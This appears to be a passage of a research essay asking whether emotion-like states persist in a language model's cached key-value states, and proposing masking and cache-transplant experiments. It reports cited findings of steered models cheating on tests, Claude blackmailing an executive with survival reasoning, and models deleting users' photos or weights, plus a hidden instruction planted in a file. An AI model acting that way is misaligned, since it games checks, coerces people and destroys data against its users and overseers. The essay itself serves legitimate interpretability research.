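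Both successful models have layers that attend only to a window of recent text. Training with these layers may have led them to pass information forward, but they also differ from the other models in many ways. Failures are hard to interpret too, because a model may have retained the code in a form it couldn't use, or losing its oldest cached states may have disrupted its attention. Even in the successful cases, the text began with a notice that this was a memory test and that a secret code was coming, whereas a complaint about failing tests comes with no instruction to remember it.

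### Traces of an erased passage

When software removes a misleading passage from the cache, any information about it that remains in later states is unwanted. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026; a different Li from the one who changed the account roles) point out in *KVEraser* that removing the passage's own states stops the model from re-reading it but doesn't remove the information retained in later states.

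The main test placed two sentences in a long text, each giving a different "magic number" for the same name. The software then had to erase the earlier sentence so that the model would report only the later number. Recomputing everything after the erased sentence worked almost perfectly. Compaction, which left the later states unchanged, did not work reliably, and neither did telling the model to ignore the sentence. When these methods failed, the model often gave extra numbers alongside the right one. Recomputing only 15% of the later text, either right after the erased sentence or near the end, was not enough either.

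This seems to conflict with a result from Cai and Cai, in which an explicit update replaced the stored value in all 96 cases. But their update stated that the value had changed, whereas the second magic number came with no statement that it replaced the first. Similarly, a later message to the coding assistant might work better if it explicitly withdraws the complaint than if it just moves on.

Li and colleagues also tested an instruction to choose a particular wrong tool, hidden in a file that the model had processed. Such an instruction is closer to a lasting tendency than a number is, because it affects what the model does next. Removing the file and recomputing the later text worked better than any of the methods that needed less computation. Those methods may have left some of the instruction's influence in place or damaged the cache in some other way.

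The paper's own method trains a small add-on to replace the erased passage's states with new ones that counteract its influence. On the magic numbers, it did about as well as full recomputation, even though it left the later text's states unchanged. Normal behaviour after an edit therefore doesn't show that the later states carry nothing from the erased passage, since something else in the cache may be cancelling its effect.

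### What would have to be true of emotion

The retained states can evidently carry facts, codes, decisions and intermediate results of reasoning. To carry frustration, they would have to work without much of what helped in these experiments. Li's prompts contained a decision that the network could work out in advance, and the code tests included a notice that there would be something to remember. A request to move a meeting gives the network no obvious reason to store anything about the failed tests. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors were mostly inactive at neutral words, though the network might store frustration in another form.

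The model would also have to use what it stored. Cai and Cai's probes read the hidden state perfectly at sentences from which the model could not recover it. So a probe could find frustration at the word "email" without showing that the frustration made the reply curt. The small capacity they measured might be less of an obstacle, because a model may be able to carry a distinction with two values, such as whether the session has gone well or badly. A more specific emotion, such as annoyance with the tests but not with the user, would need more capacity.

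Even then, the later states might store only the fact that three attempts had failed, much as Li's states store a decision. The network could derive a curt tone from that fact when it started to write, so it would create the emotion representation anew each time.

Tone also extends over a whole text, while most of these experiments scored a single choice or a short reply. If a cached state made the assistant open an email with "Tuesday is off", those words could keep the rest of the email curt, and the cached state might matter only for the first few words.

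## Can an emotional state exist in activations without emotional text?

Deleting the complaint removes emotional text from the context. With steering, a researcher keeps the text unemotional and adds to the activations the pattern that emotional text would normally produce. Suppose the coding assistant had never failed or complained, but a researcher added the "frustrated" vector while it wrote the email. If the email came out curt, no earlier emotional words could explain it.

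### Cheating in composed prose

In the best-known result, Claude's rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% when Sofroniew and colleagues changed the steering strength along the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 (strengths are fractions of the typical activation size). When asked to sum a list impossibly fast, Claude cheated in 30% of unsteered runs. Steering towards "desperate" or against "calm" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 100%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0%.

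In a transcript steered towards "desperate", Claude tried the sensible solution, saw the largest test fail and noticed that most of the test lists were evenly spaced. It then wrote a function that checks ten entries and applies a formula, which would give a wrong total for a list that broke the pattern outside those ten entries. The researchers found "no clearly visible signs of desperation or emotion" there. When steered against "calm", Claude cheated in much the same way, but it wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and asked whether it was supposed to "CHEAT". These visible signs of emotion grew with the steering strength.

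Steering with the "desperate" vector sometimes makes the prose visibly emotional. In the scenario where Claude can blackmail an executive, steering towards "desperate" at 0.05 led to blackmail in 72% of runs, and the reasoning was frantic ("It's my only chance to survive"). Steering against "nervous" also made blackmail more common, but Claude sounded confident and expressed few moral doubts. The vector and the task evidently both affect how much of a steered state a reader can see.

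In the composed transcript, the vector worked without any emotional words for Claude to re-read. But Claude could still re-read the failed tests, which raise the "desperate" reading even without steering, so the vector may have amplified a response that the text had already started.

### Distress from neutral prompts

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, used text without such a start. They derived a "pain" vector for each of 25 open-weight models by contrasting sentences about painful situations with sentences about fear, anger, bad news and neutral events. Their notion of pain includes grief, humiliation and repeated failure. They then steered each model with its vector as it continued 50 prompts about everyday actions, such as "The computer finishes the update. I feel:".

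Without steering, the completions contained no distress. As the steering strength increased, every model's completions moved from vague discomfort to statements of worthlessness and failure, and finally to repetition or nonsense. The models rarely mentioned bodily pain, although some of the sentences used to make the vector described physical injuries, so they were not just repeating the source material. But ending the prompt with "I feel:" leads a model to name a feeling, and once it has written one gloomy word, its context contains emotional text.

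Measuring a model's choices avoids both problems. When Tagliabue and colleagues offered steered Qwen 2.5 models a choice of buttons, the models pressed ones that deleted the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering. The researchers had fine-tuned these models to stop them denying that they have feelings. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) repeated part of the test without the fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-32B could press a button that deleted the user's photographs or one that turned on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80.2% of trials under the pain vector and in none without steering. A choice counted only if the reply began with a button's name, so the model had not yet written anything emotional when it chose.

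A sadness vector of the same length led to the deletion in 29.2% of trials, a random vector in 22.5% and a fear vector in 3.2%. The effect was therefore fairly specific to pain, but general disruption seems to explain some of it. Tagliabue and colleagues think that the vector interferes with avoiding harm more than it motivates the model to escape pain. The pain vector was also large, at about 0.6 of the typical activation size in most of these models, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues used at most 0.1 for the cheating tests.

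### What continuous steering leaves open

All of these experiments kept the vector on while the model wrote or chose, so they don't show that the network would have sustained the state without it, or that such a state arises on its own. The three failed tests might never push the activations as far as the vector did without also making the model write something emotional.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested whether a network computes something from an added vector that preserves its effect after the vector is removed. The researchers added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers between had computed. In all 14 cases, across a Qwen and a Llama model, the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around block 18 to 25. The effect therefore depended on the vector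 still being present through most of the network.

Those tasks involved words rather than emotions, and the test covers only the layers at a given token. Each layer between the addition and the subtraction stores keys and values that contain the vector's influence. Later tokens can attend to these, so the vector could still affect later text even if it leaves nothing lasting at its own position.

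### An emotion kept in an external store

In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (Glover, May 2026), the emotion outlasted the conversation that produced it, but only because software saved it. Glover had Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, process short accounts of threatening experiences, such as being robbed in an abandoned warehouse district, and of pleasant ones in a sunny marketplace. For each account, he stored a vector built from the 50 late-layer activation features that most distinguished that account from the others. When a new scene resembled a stored one, the software added the stored vector at every token of the model's response.

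Glover compared four conditions: no memory, a written description of the past experiences, the stored vector alone, and both together. In the first test, Gemma continued stories set in places that resembled the warehouse district to varying degrees, and another model, which didn't know the condition, rated how threatening each continuation was. The slope measures how much the threat rating rose as the resemblance increased.

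| Condition | Slope of threat rating | Good choices |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.56 | 20% |
| Stored vector | 0.80 | 22% |
| Written description | 1.20 | 52% |
| Both | 1.13 | 80% |

The vector alone, without any text about the earlier experiences, made the stories more sensitive to danger, but the written description had a larger effect. The last column shows a second test, in which Gemma chose between a path where earlier travellers had been hurt and one where they had arrived safely. In this test the vector alone made no difference, but adding it to the description raised the share of good choices from 52% to 80%.

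The second result is weaker. It rests on 40 valid responses per condition, at a strength of 0.20, which made about half of all responses go off topic. None of the four conditions combined the description with an unrelated vector of the same size. Such a vector might also have weakened Gemma's strong preference for the bad path's colour.

In both tests, the stored file preserved the emotion between the experience and the later scene, and the software put the vector back at each token. Gemma's own activations did not preserve it. Glover also tried fading the vector out over the first 5 to 20 tokens, and performance got worse. Fading should have mattered less if the first few steered tokens had created a self-sustaining state, though a model this small may be a poor guide to larger ones.

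### Steering, stopping and measuring

To test persistence, the researcher has to switch the vector off. In the coding example, the researcher would add the "frustrated" vector while the assistant answered a neutral question, stop, and then ask for the email. The words of that first answer might already be curt, so a second run would process exactly the same words without any steering and ask for the email again. If K(words, vector) is the average curtness of the email, then

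after-effect = K(same words, vector on earlier) − K(same words, no vector)

Both runs contain the same text, so any difference must come from the cached states. A positive result would show that leftover states can affect the email's tone, but not which ones do. The steered tokens take the place of the complaint, and unless the researcher also hides them, the model can attend directly to them as well as to the neutral tokens after them when it writes the email.

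Sofroniew and colleagues came close to this design when they tested Claude's preferences. They asked Claude to choose between two activities and applied an emotion vector only to the tokens that described one of them. Claude chose a few tokens later, with the vector off and the words unchanged. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's Elo rating by 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Under the usual Elo formula, a 212-point lead means winning about 77% of comparisons. An emotion that exists only in the cached states of earlier tokens can therefore change a later choice, at least over a short distance and at the high strength of 0.5.

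The cache can also carry such an influence through a whole reply. Instead of steering activations, *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) edits the stored keys and values at one token position, once, after the model has processed the prompt. Every later token can attend to the edited entries, so this single change keeps affecting the model's behaviour. It works like a complaint that remains in the context, except that the edit adds no text.

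### The word that Claude disowned

An introspection experiment shows in more detail how a model can consult its earlier states. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He inserted a random word, such as "bread", in place of its answer, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally said the word was an accident.

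Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the same words but added a vector for "bread" to the activations before the inserted reply. Claude now tended to accept the word as intended, and made up a reason why it had come to mind. When he instead added the vector after the reply, during the question about whether Claude had meant it, this had no similar effect. So the effect required the representation of bread to be at the earlier positions.

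Lindsey describes two ways Claude could judge whether a word was its own. It could recompute what it would have said, look up the prediction it had already computed before the reply, or do something in between. In any of these cases, Claude's answer depended on earlier cached states that had changed while the text had not.

For the coding assistant, this means the network could in principle use a state it computed before the email began, instead of inferring the mood from the words alone. But Lindsey's vectors represented random words, and the model was asked about authorship. The experiment shows that the model can use an altered past state when a question requires it, whereas a lingering mood would have to affect an email unrelated to the mood.

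Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) separated steering from measurement more strictly in *Latent Introspection*. They steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed a fixed first exchange, then switched the vector off and asked the model whether anybody had injected a concept. The nine concepts included love, fear and death as well as cats and bread. Because the exchange was the same with and without steering, the model could not infer the answer from the text.

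When asked directly, the model almost always said no, and steering raised the average probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the first message also explained how earlier states can reach later tokens, steering raised that probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Noise of the same size had almost no effect. Part of the increase may reflect general uncertainty, because steering also shifted the answers to some unrelated questions about common misconceptions, by up to 25.8 percentage points. But under the most favourable prompt, the researchers could also read from a late layer which concept they had injected, though accuracy ranged from 89% for "death" to zero for "cats" and "bread".

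The traces were thus present whether or not the model mentioned them, and the surrounding text largely determined whether they appeared in the output. A mood might likewise remain in the cache without effect until something in the conversation made it relevant.

### After-effects of pain, sadness and fear

Ferrara's study comes closest to the test the coding example requires. He added a pain, sadness or fear vector while models read a neutral task and wrote their answers, then turned it off and asked what, if anything, had changed. For comparison, he processed the same transcript again without adding a vector at any point. He needed this comparison because the answers themselves often revealed the emotion. At the highest dose, an unsteered model judged 15% to 79% of the answers written under the pain vector to express pain.

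A probe at the last token before the report told pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy when the earlier tokens had been steered, compared with 58% to 77% from the words alone. But the models rarely named pain in their reports. Qwen2.5-32B never did in 2,880 trials, and the smaller models did so no more often than the text alone would explain. After Ferrara trained a small add-on to report the state, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models reported it correctly on every held-out task, although the words were identical in every condition. The states therefore held enough information for a correct answer, though the training may have created the ability to use it.

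The tone of the reports is more relevant to the email. When Ferrara kept the pain vector on at the highest dose, the models often abandoned the requested format, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it was "so damned worthless, alone". When he switched the vector off before the question, every report at every dose followed the format. So the most dramatic effects on the prose stopped when the steering stopped, even though the steered states were still in the cache and a probe could read them.

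Some milder effects outlasted the steering. Ferrara also asked models to complete the sentence "Right now I feel". After earlier steering towards fear, a fine-tuned Qwen model named fear in 24% of completions, compared with none when it processed the same words without steering. When Llama had to choose between joy and sadness, it picked joy 86% of the time after steering towards joy and 60% of the time without steering. These are the most direct signs that an emotion can last in cached states and change what a model later writes when the wording is held constant.

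They are also exceptions. Across 162 such forced choices, steering moved the answer significantly towards the injected state in 6 and away from it in 20, so a leftover state can change what a model says without making the answer match the emotion. Llama, for instance, chose sadness over joy less often after steering towards sadness than it did from the words alone. When Qwen2.5-7B had made a harmful choice in the button test, it named pain in 5.8% of reports if Ferrara reapplied the vector to the transcript and in 15.2% if he left it out.

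In one small comparison on ordinary writing tasks, Ferrara steered Llama while it read the task and turned the vector off before it wrote the answer. About 41% of the answers differed from the unsteered ones, compared with 83% when he kept the vector on during writing. These figures combine emotional and random vectors and count an answer as different if a single word changed, so they show that steering during reading affected the later writing, but not that it changed the tone.

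Ferrara's layer-by-layer readings also suggest which path the information took. He added the vector at the output of block 16, so block 17 is the first whose keys and values contain it. In Llama, a probe at the last token before the report identified the injected state less than half the time up to block 16, and more than 99% of the time from block 17 onwards. The question's tokens were not steered, so they could not pick up the vector's influence before block 17 or pass it on before block 18. The information at block 17 must therefore have come directly from the steered tokens, which corresponds to re-reading the complaint. The question's tokens may also have carried it in later blocks, but neither Ferrara nor Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested this by hiding the steered tokens.

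## How can the two explanations be tested against each other?

In Ferrara's experiment, the model could read the steered tokens throughout, so the results don't show what neutral text can carry by itself. A direct test would start with real emotional text, then hide it from the model while keeping the cached states of the neutral text that followed. No published study appears to have done this, although one recent experiment includes several parts of the test.

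### The same words with a different hidden valence

Berg and Kaiser had seven open-weight models "visit" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. In each conversation, the model described its experience in each zone six times and then chose one zone to continue in. During the turns about one zone, the researchers steered the model along a valence vector, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant. They had derived it from short first-person passages about four positive states, such as relief, and four negative ones, including frustration. They switched the steering off for the other zone and for the choice, which they measured as

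margin = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

Steering also changed the descriptions. Under negative steering, OLMo-2-32B wrote of a silence "so heavy it feels like it's crushing my chest". Such words were enough to shift the choice even when the researchers reprocessed the conversation without steering. In a second version, the researchers therefore had the model write every description unsteered and added the vector only when it reprocessed the finished text. With the text unchanged, the vector raised the margin in one conversation from 1.78 to 3.53, which increased the odds in favour of the steered zone from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1.

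The effect was robust in five of the seven models. The exceptions were Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Soligo and colleagues measured a lot of frustration. When the researchers asked which zone the model would avoid, the effect reversed, as expected if the hidden state makes a zone attractive or unattractive. Vectors for unrelated contrasts, such as indoor and outdoor, had smaller effects in the same five models. In three models, the researchers reduced the steering to one thirty-second of full strength, or about 1% to 2% of the typical activation size, and still detected the effect.

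This is further evidence that an emotional difference in cached states can change a later choice. But the model could still read the steered turns, so the effect may have come from re-reading their text.

The state also seems to have become attached to the zone, which makes it unlike a mood. In a variant, the text described visits by a person called Maya instead of by the model. Steering during Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.08 in the three models tested. It also moved the model's prediction of what a third person, who had never been to either zone, would choose. For frustration to make an assistant write a curt email about a meeting, the state would have to carry over to something unrelated to its source.

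Two other studies address the question less directly. Berg and Kaiser say an April 2026 study by Sauers and colleagues found that brief steering can leave emotion-related traces detectable hundreds of tokens later. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 tends to repeat a refusal or a flattering answer even when the researchers keep the next question the same and vary only what came before. The earlier text remains in the context, so this comparison can't show how the habit persists.

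### Matched histories

The cleanest test of retained emotion compares two conversations. One contains the assistant's complaint, and the other replaces it with a calm passage of the same number of tokens. Both then continue with the same neutral exchange, in which the user asks how many days there are in March and the assistant answers. The researcher writes this exchange in advance so that neither passage can affect its wording.

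1. The network processes each conversation up to the end of the neutral exchange, with everything visible.
2. The researcher masks the complaint in one conversation and the calm passage in the other.
3. The user's request for an email arrives, and the model writes the email with the mask still in place.

If K is the average curtness of the emails, then

retained effect = K(neutral exchange processed after the complaint) − K(neutral exchange processed after the calm passage)

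The model can attend to the same words at the same positions in both conversations. The conversations differ only in what the network could attend to when it computed the cached states of the neutral exchange, so any difference between the emails must come from those states. Cai and Cai used the same logic when they hid a setting such as "online" or "offline".

The mask has to be in place before the request. Otherwise, the network could attend to the complaint while processing the word "email", and the emotion would only have to last from the request to the reply. The marker that ends the assistant's turn comes straight after the complaint and might hold a summary of it, so hiding the marker as well would show whether the neutral words themselves retain anything.

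The researcher can check the software by recomputing the neutral exchange with both passages hidden. The two conversations then involve the same calculation, so every possible email should have the same probability in both, apart from rounding differences. If the probabilities differ by more than that, the mask is not fully hiding the passages.

A cache transplant would test the same idea without a mask. The researcher leaves the calm passage readable but replaces the cached states of the neutral exchange with those computed after the complaint. If the emails become curter, the transplanted states must be responsible. The transplant has to include both keys and values, because Berg and Kaiser found that keys carried most of the valence effect in Llama 3.1 8B but values carried most of it in Qwen3-14B.

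The transplant must not introduce information about words that are absent from the receiving run's context. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) overwrote a model's entire cache with one from a run under a different persona. That cache also encoded everything the model had written in the other run, so the study added a control in which both runs used the same tokens. With matched histories, the fixed neutral exchange provides this control because its tokens are the same in both runs.

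### Measuring the tone

The most direct measure is a blind rating, in which a judge sees only the email and decides whether it is curt. Masking can distort this measure by changing the length of the reply. When Zhou and colleagues masked old records in a task about quantities, two Gemma models reached the length limit in 117 of 120 replies, 103 of which already contained the complete correct answer. An email that rambles might seem less curt for reasons unrelated to mood, so the researcher should count failures to stop separately.

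The probabilities of set phrases can reveal an effect too small to show up in the finished email. For example, the researcher could compare how probable the openings "Tuesday is off" and "Would it be possible" are. Cai and Cai found hidden information this way in Gemma-4-12B for 8 of 16 phrasings, even though the model's freely written answers did not show it. But the ratio of the two probabilities can mislead on its own. In the quantity task, masking raised the probability of the correct answer relative to the outdated one in all eight models. In seven of them, however, the correct answer itself became less probable, and the ratio rose only because the outdated answer's probability fell even more. The researcher should therefore report both probabilities.

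Emotion probes can show whether the model's states during the neutral exchange differ at all, including at the colon before the reply, but their readings are noisy on ordinary text. In a base model (one without chat training), *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that emotion vectors often peaked on tokens such as "didn't" or part of a citation. Such tokens accounted for 51.5% of the peaks, compared with 66.0% for random directions. A patent for a combustion engine was among the passages that most strongly activated both the "desperate" and "surprised" vectors. Matched histories remove much of this noise because the same odd tokens appear in both conversations, so their effects largely cancel.

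A choice task tests whether the state affects more than style. The options should have nothing to do with the coding session, so that the model cannot treat the failures as a reason for its choice. Different measures may well give different results. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), a text meant to induce gratitude raised the average on a direct check to 4.85, compared with 3.75 for a control text. On a less direct measure of concern, the averages were almost identical, at 6.49 and 6.51. With only the second measure, the text would have seemed to have no effect.

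Asking the model how it feels is a weaker test than watching what it does. When Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that switched off steering, it used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with about 7% under random vectors. In one conversation, it denied having personal experiences in the same turn in which it called the tool. (That experiment didn't separate the effect of the words from that of the cached states.)

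### Controls

Masking, like deletion, can change the email just by shifting the network's attention. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) argues that removing distracting entries from a long cache can even improve the model's use of the rest. Zhou and colleagues control for this by masking an equally long neutral note elsewhere in the context:

effect of hiding the complaint = K(complaint masked) − K(neutral note masked)

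The first tokens of the conversation should stay visible in every condition. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) measured a model's attention as it replied to emotional messages. On average, 34.8% went to the token that marks the beginning of the text, 44.7% to tokens from the chat template, such as speaker labels, and only 5.8% to the user's message. A mask that covered the opening token would redirect about a third of the model's attention, so the result might have little to do with the complaint.

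The researcher should also test several emotions. If complaints, frightened messages and joyful ones all make the email curt, the retained states may reflect a general disturbance. The emotions may also last for different lengths of time. *From Encoding to Generation* found that the vector for the user's emotion was still the best match for the reply in 85% of cases for "grateful" but only 10% for "furious". It measured how closely the reply resembled the user's emotion, and a good reply to a furious user is rarely furious, so the low figure doesn't contradict Zhang and Zhong's finding that anger stays detectable for a long time.

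A hidden state might preserve only whether things went well or badly. When Cai and Cai hid the source of a value, its positive or negative meaning carried over in all three models they tested, but the exact word did not carry over in Qwen3-8B. The study of emotion should therefore compare pleasant with unpleasant passages as well as frustration with fear.

A factual memory task, such as the register questions from Cai and Cai, shows whether the method can work at all in the chosen model. If the model cannot answer even these questions with the source hidden, we can learn very little from its failure to show retained frustration.

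Finally, the neutral exchange should vary in length, perhaps from 20 tokens to 2,000. An effect that disappears after 20 tokens would hardly explain a tone that lasts for the rest of a session. The researcher could also hide different parts of the exchange to locate the information. In Cai and Cai's experiments with Gemma-4-12B, the sentence that referred directly to the hidden source carried the answer, while a later sentence that referred to the first carried almost nothing without the first. If frustration behaved the same way, hiding the first neutral reply would remove most of the effect.

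### An invented example with numbers

Matched histories test whether retained states matter, but they exclude the wording path by design. To measure all three paths, the researcher lets the assistant write its own replies after the complaint and after the calm passage. The following invented figures show what the share of curt emails might be.

| Condition | Share of curt emails | Paths left open |
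|---|---|---|
| Complaint visible | 0.60 | All three |
| Complaint masked | 0.45 | Retained-state and wording |
| Complaint masked, later states rebuilt | 0.25 | Wording |
| Neutral history | 0.20 | None |

The total effect of the complaint is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, and each step down the table removes one path:

re-reading = 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15

retained states = 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20

wording = 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05

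Half of the effect would then come from retained states. The last figure needs a check, because the researcher masks a passage in the third condition but not in the fourth. If masking the calm passage raised the neutral rate from 0.20 to 0.25, the mask would explain the whole difference, leaving no evidence of a wording effect.

With 200 independent emails in each condition, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.29 for the retained-state effect and from about −0.03 to 0.13 for the wording effect, so the wording effect might not exist. Narrowing the wording effect's margin of error to 0.03 would take about 1,500 emails per condition. These should come from many different complaints, since emails written after a single complaint would show only that complaint's effect.

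The division also depends on which path the researcher blocks first. After rebuilding the later states, the researcher could make the complaint readable again while the model processes the request and writes the email, so that only the retained-state path is blocked. Suppose 55% of the emails are then curt.

| | Complaint readable | Complaint masked |
|---|---|---|
| Original later states | 0.60 | 0.45 |
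| Rebuilt later states | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Blocking retained states first lowers the rate by only 0.05, from 0.60 to 0.55. Blocking re-reading next lowers it by another 0.30, to 0.25. The two effects still add up to 0.35, but re-reading now seems to account for most of it. This happens because either path can partly replace the other, so the retained states matter much more when the complaint is hidden than when the model can re-read it.

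Neither order is the correct one. Averaging the two gives 0.225 for re-reading and 0.125 for retained states. This may be a convenient summary, but it hides the overlap between them, so it is better to report all four rates. If the fourth rate had been 0.40 instead of 0.55, the paths would have contributed independently and the order would not have mattered.

### Retained emotion or a retained fact?

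If the matched histories produce different emails, the neutral exchange may have retained either frustration or only the fact that the tests failed. Glover could compare emotion with factual knowledge by supplying one as a vector and the other as a written description, but an ordinary cache may hold both in the same keys and values.

One control is to vary the facts and the tone separately, using four passages of equal length.

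| | Agitated | Matter-of-fact |
|---|---|---|
| Tests failed | "Three attempts and it still fails. I'm sick of this." | "Three attempts have been made. The tests still fail." |
| Tests passed | "Three attempts before it passed. I'm sick of this." | "Three attempts were made. The tests now pass." |

If the emails are curt after both passages about failure, whatever their tone, the later states probably carry the fact that the tests failed. If the emails are curt after both agitated passages, including the one in which the tests passed, the failure can't be the explanation. The researcher could strengthen this control by stating the test outcome in the neutral exchange. The outcome would then remain visible whichever passage was hidden, so the later states would not have to carry it.

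The model should also answer questions about the hidden session, such as whether the tests passed and whether the assistant was upset. Berg and Kaiser ran a version of this check by asking models to repeat an earlier passage word for word. In most models, accuracy stayed high under stronger steering, so the vector evidently had not changed the choice by garbling the text. Those models could still read the passage, but with the source hidden, the same kind of question would measure what the later states preserve.

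A more direct approach is to remove the emotional part of the later states. *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?* (2026) describes a way to obtain a suitable vector by pairing two descriptions of the same event:

emotion vector = average of (activations for the emotional description − activations for the neutral description)

Since both descriptions report the same facts, much of the factual content cancels out. The researchers averaged over 6,927 memories and set aside another 1,103 for testing. In the coding example, the researcher would remove the component along this vector from the activations while the model processes the neutral exchange. If the emails became courteous but the model could still say that the tests had failed, the retained emotion would be the better explanation. Removing a random direction should not make the emails courteous.

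Even then, the model might retain the fact that somebody was upset and write curtly to stay in character. To test this, the researcher could attribute the same complaint to another programmer in a quoted log. If the emails were just as curt, the later states would probably not be tracking the assistant's own frustration, just as the models in Berg and Kaiser's study did not favour their own visits over Maya's. If only the assistant's own complaint had an effect, the result would be closer to what people mean by a lingering mood, although a model could also learn to use retained facts to keep its own character consistent.

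### What each result would support

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Masking the complaint brings curtness down to the neutral level | Re-reading | The later states may hold frustration that the model didn't use |
| Masking changes little, but rebuilding removes the curtness | Retained states | They may hold a fact instead of an emotion |
| Curtness remains after rebuilding but is absent in a neutral history | Wording | The mask itself may have affected the tone |
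| Emails differ between matched histories | Retained states | They may hold a fact instead of an emotion |
| Probes differ between matched histories, but emails and choices do not | Later states hold information related to the emotion | The model may never use it, or the effect may be too small to detect |
| Nothing differs between matched histories, but the factual task works | Evidence against a sizeable retained effect in this model | Small effects, other emotions and longer emotional passages |
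| Nothing differs between matched histories, and the factual task fails | Neither explanation | The test may have been unable to detect a retained state |
| Masking a neutral note changes the tone as much as masking the complaint | Neither explanation | The change may be due to general disruption |
| Emails are no curter with the complaint visible | Neither explanation | This model may have no lasting tone to explain |

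Researchers who find no difference should report the largest effect their test could have missed. Finding no difference in 200 emails, for example, would not rule out a modest retained effect. The result would also apply only to the method used to produce the emotion, since twenty turns of rejection might strongly affect later text even if one complaint did not.

### Why the test needs access to the model

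To run this experiment, a researcher has to block attention to chosen positions, save the keys and values, and insert them into another run. That requires published weights or the developer's help. Only Anthropic, for example, could run the full test on Claude or arrange for someone else to do so. A chat user can't run it, because editing a message doesn't preserve the later cached states. Ordinary API access isn't enough either, because it only lets the researcher send text and receive text or, at most, some token probabilities.

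Published weights are not enough if the model stores its past in something other than a plain cache of keys and values. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) reports that every model family it covers except Meta's has moved its newest model away from such a cache within a year. Some of these models keep a recurrent state, which masking does not change. Results from an older transformer that relies only on attention would be easier to interpret.

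The result also depends on how the model was trained. Berg and Kaiser found that hidden valence had almost no effect on choice in the base version of the OLMo models. The effect appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, a training stage that uses pairs of better and worse replies. A null result from a base model would therefore be weak evidence about chatbots.

It would make sense to begin with Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-32B. Gemma 3 27B becomes frustrated without steering, so a researcher could use complaints it wrote itself, but it did not show a robust effect of hidden valence. Qwen2.5-32B did show one, but the researcher would probably have to write its complaint for it, because the models that Soligo and colleagues tested outside the Gemma and Gemini families rarely became frustrated.

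## Which results would justify calling the state internal?

Suppose a researcher runs the test with matched histories and finds that the cached states of the neutral exchange made the emails curter. Whether this makes the frustration "internal" depends on which of at least five meanings of the word we use, because a state can be internal in one sense but not in another.

| What "internal" means | Result that would support it |
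|---|---|
| Causal: the state affects what the model writes | Removing the "frustrated" vector from the activations makes the email courteous |
| Hidden: a reader can't find the state in the text | A probe predicts which emails will be curt better than a judge who has read the transcript |
| Retained: the state outlasts access to its source | The emails differ between matched histories |
| Continuous: the state stays active, and the network doesn't reconstruct it when needed | With the complaint hidden, a probe finds the emotion at every neutral token |
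| Own: the state belongs to the speaker, not to whichever character the network is representing | The assistant's own complaint makes the email curt, but the same complaint quoted from another programmer does not |

A model can retain a state without keeping it continuously active. The cached states of the word "email", for example, could hold frustration that has no effect until the assistant starts to write. A steady probe reading also doesn't prove that the state is retained, because the network could attend to the complaint at every token and work out the frustration afresh each time. Strictly speaking, an ordinary transformer can't keep anything active, since it computes a new vector for each token. At most, each token could pick up the frustration from the one before. A recurrent network comes closer to keeping a state active, because it revises its state instead of replacing it.

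Each experiment so far has shown only some of the properties that an internal state would need. When Claude cheated under constant steering while writing calmly, its "desperate" state was causal and hidden, but Claude may not have retained it. The passcode that Kontonis and colleagues planted was hidden and retained, but they didn't show that it changed the model's reasoning. The valence that Berg and Kaiser added was causal and did not show in the words, but it had just as strong an effect when the text was about Maya, so it was not the model's own.

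Whether a state is hidden also depends on the reader. In Gemma, frustration probes helped predict rule-breaking when a judge's frustration score did not. The state was therefore hidden from that judge, but a more perceptive one might have noticed it.

### Only conditioning on text?

On one view, if software can rebuild a state from a transcript, the state is only conditioning on text, meaning that each new word depends on the words before it. A complaint in the transcript makes curt words more likely, much as "Once upon a" makes "time" more likely, and calling this a mood would add nothing to the explanation.

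The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds a similar position, although he writes about consciousness rather than mood. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises his argument. Memories, beliefs and character carry over from one moment to the next in people, but Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next in a language model. He thinks this connection is too weak for anyone to persist through the conversation, and he calls the impression that someone does a "persisting interlocutor illusion".

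Some engineering work treats the cache in a way that fits this view. *KV-LTM* (2026) proposes saving the cache of every session with a personal assistant so that the software doesn't have to process the old text again. The text remains "the memory of record", and the cache only saves computation. If the cache expires or the developer changes the model, the assistant rereads the text.

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) claims that no information persists between calls to a model. The software resends the whole conversation each time, and memory features insert stored notes into the prompt. That claim is too strong for systems that keep the cache between turns, but if such a system discarded the cache and reprocessed the full conversation, the user would notice little except a delay.

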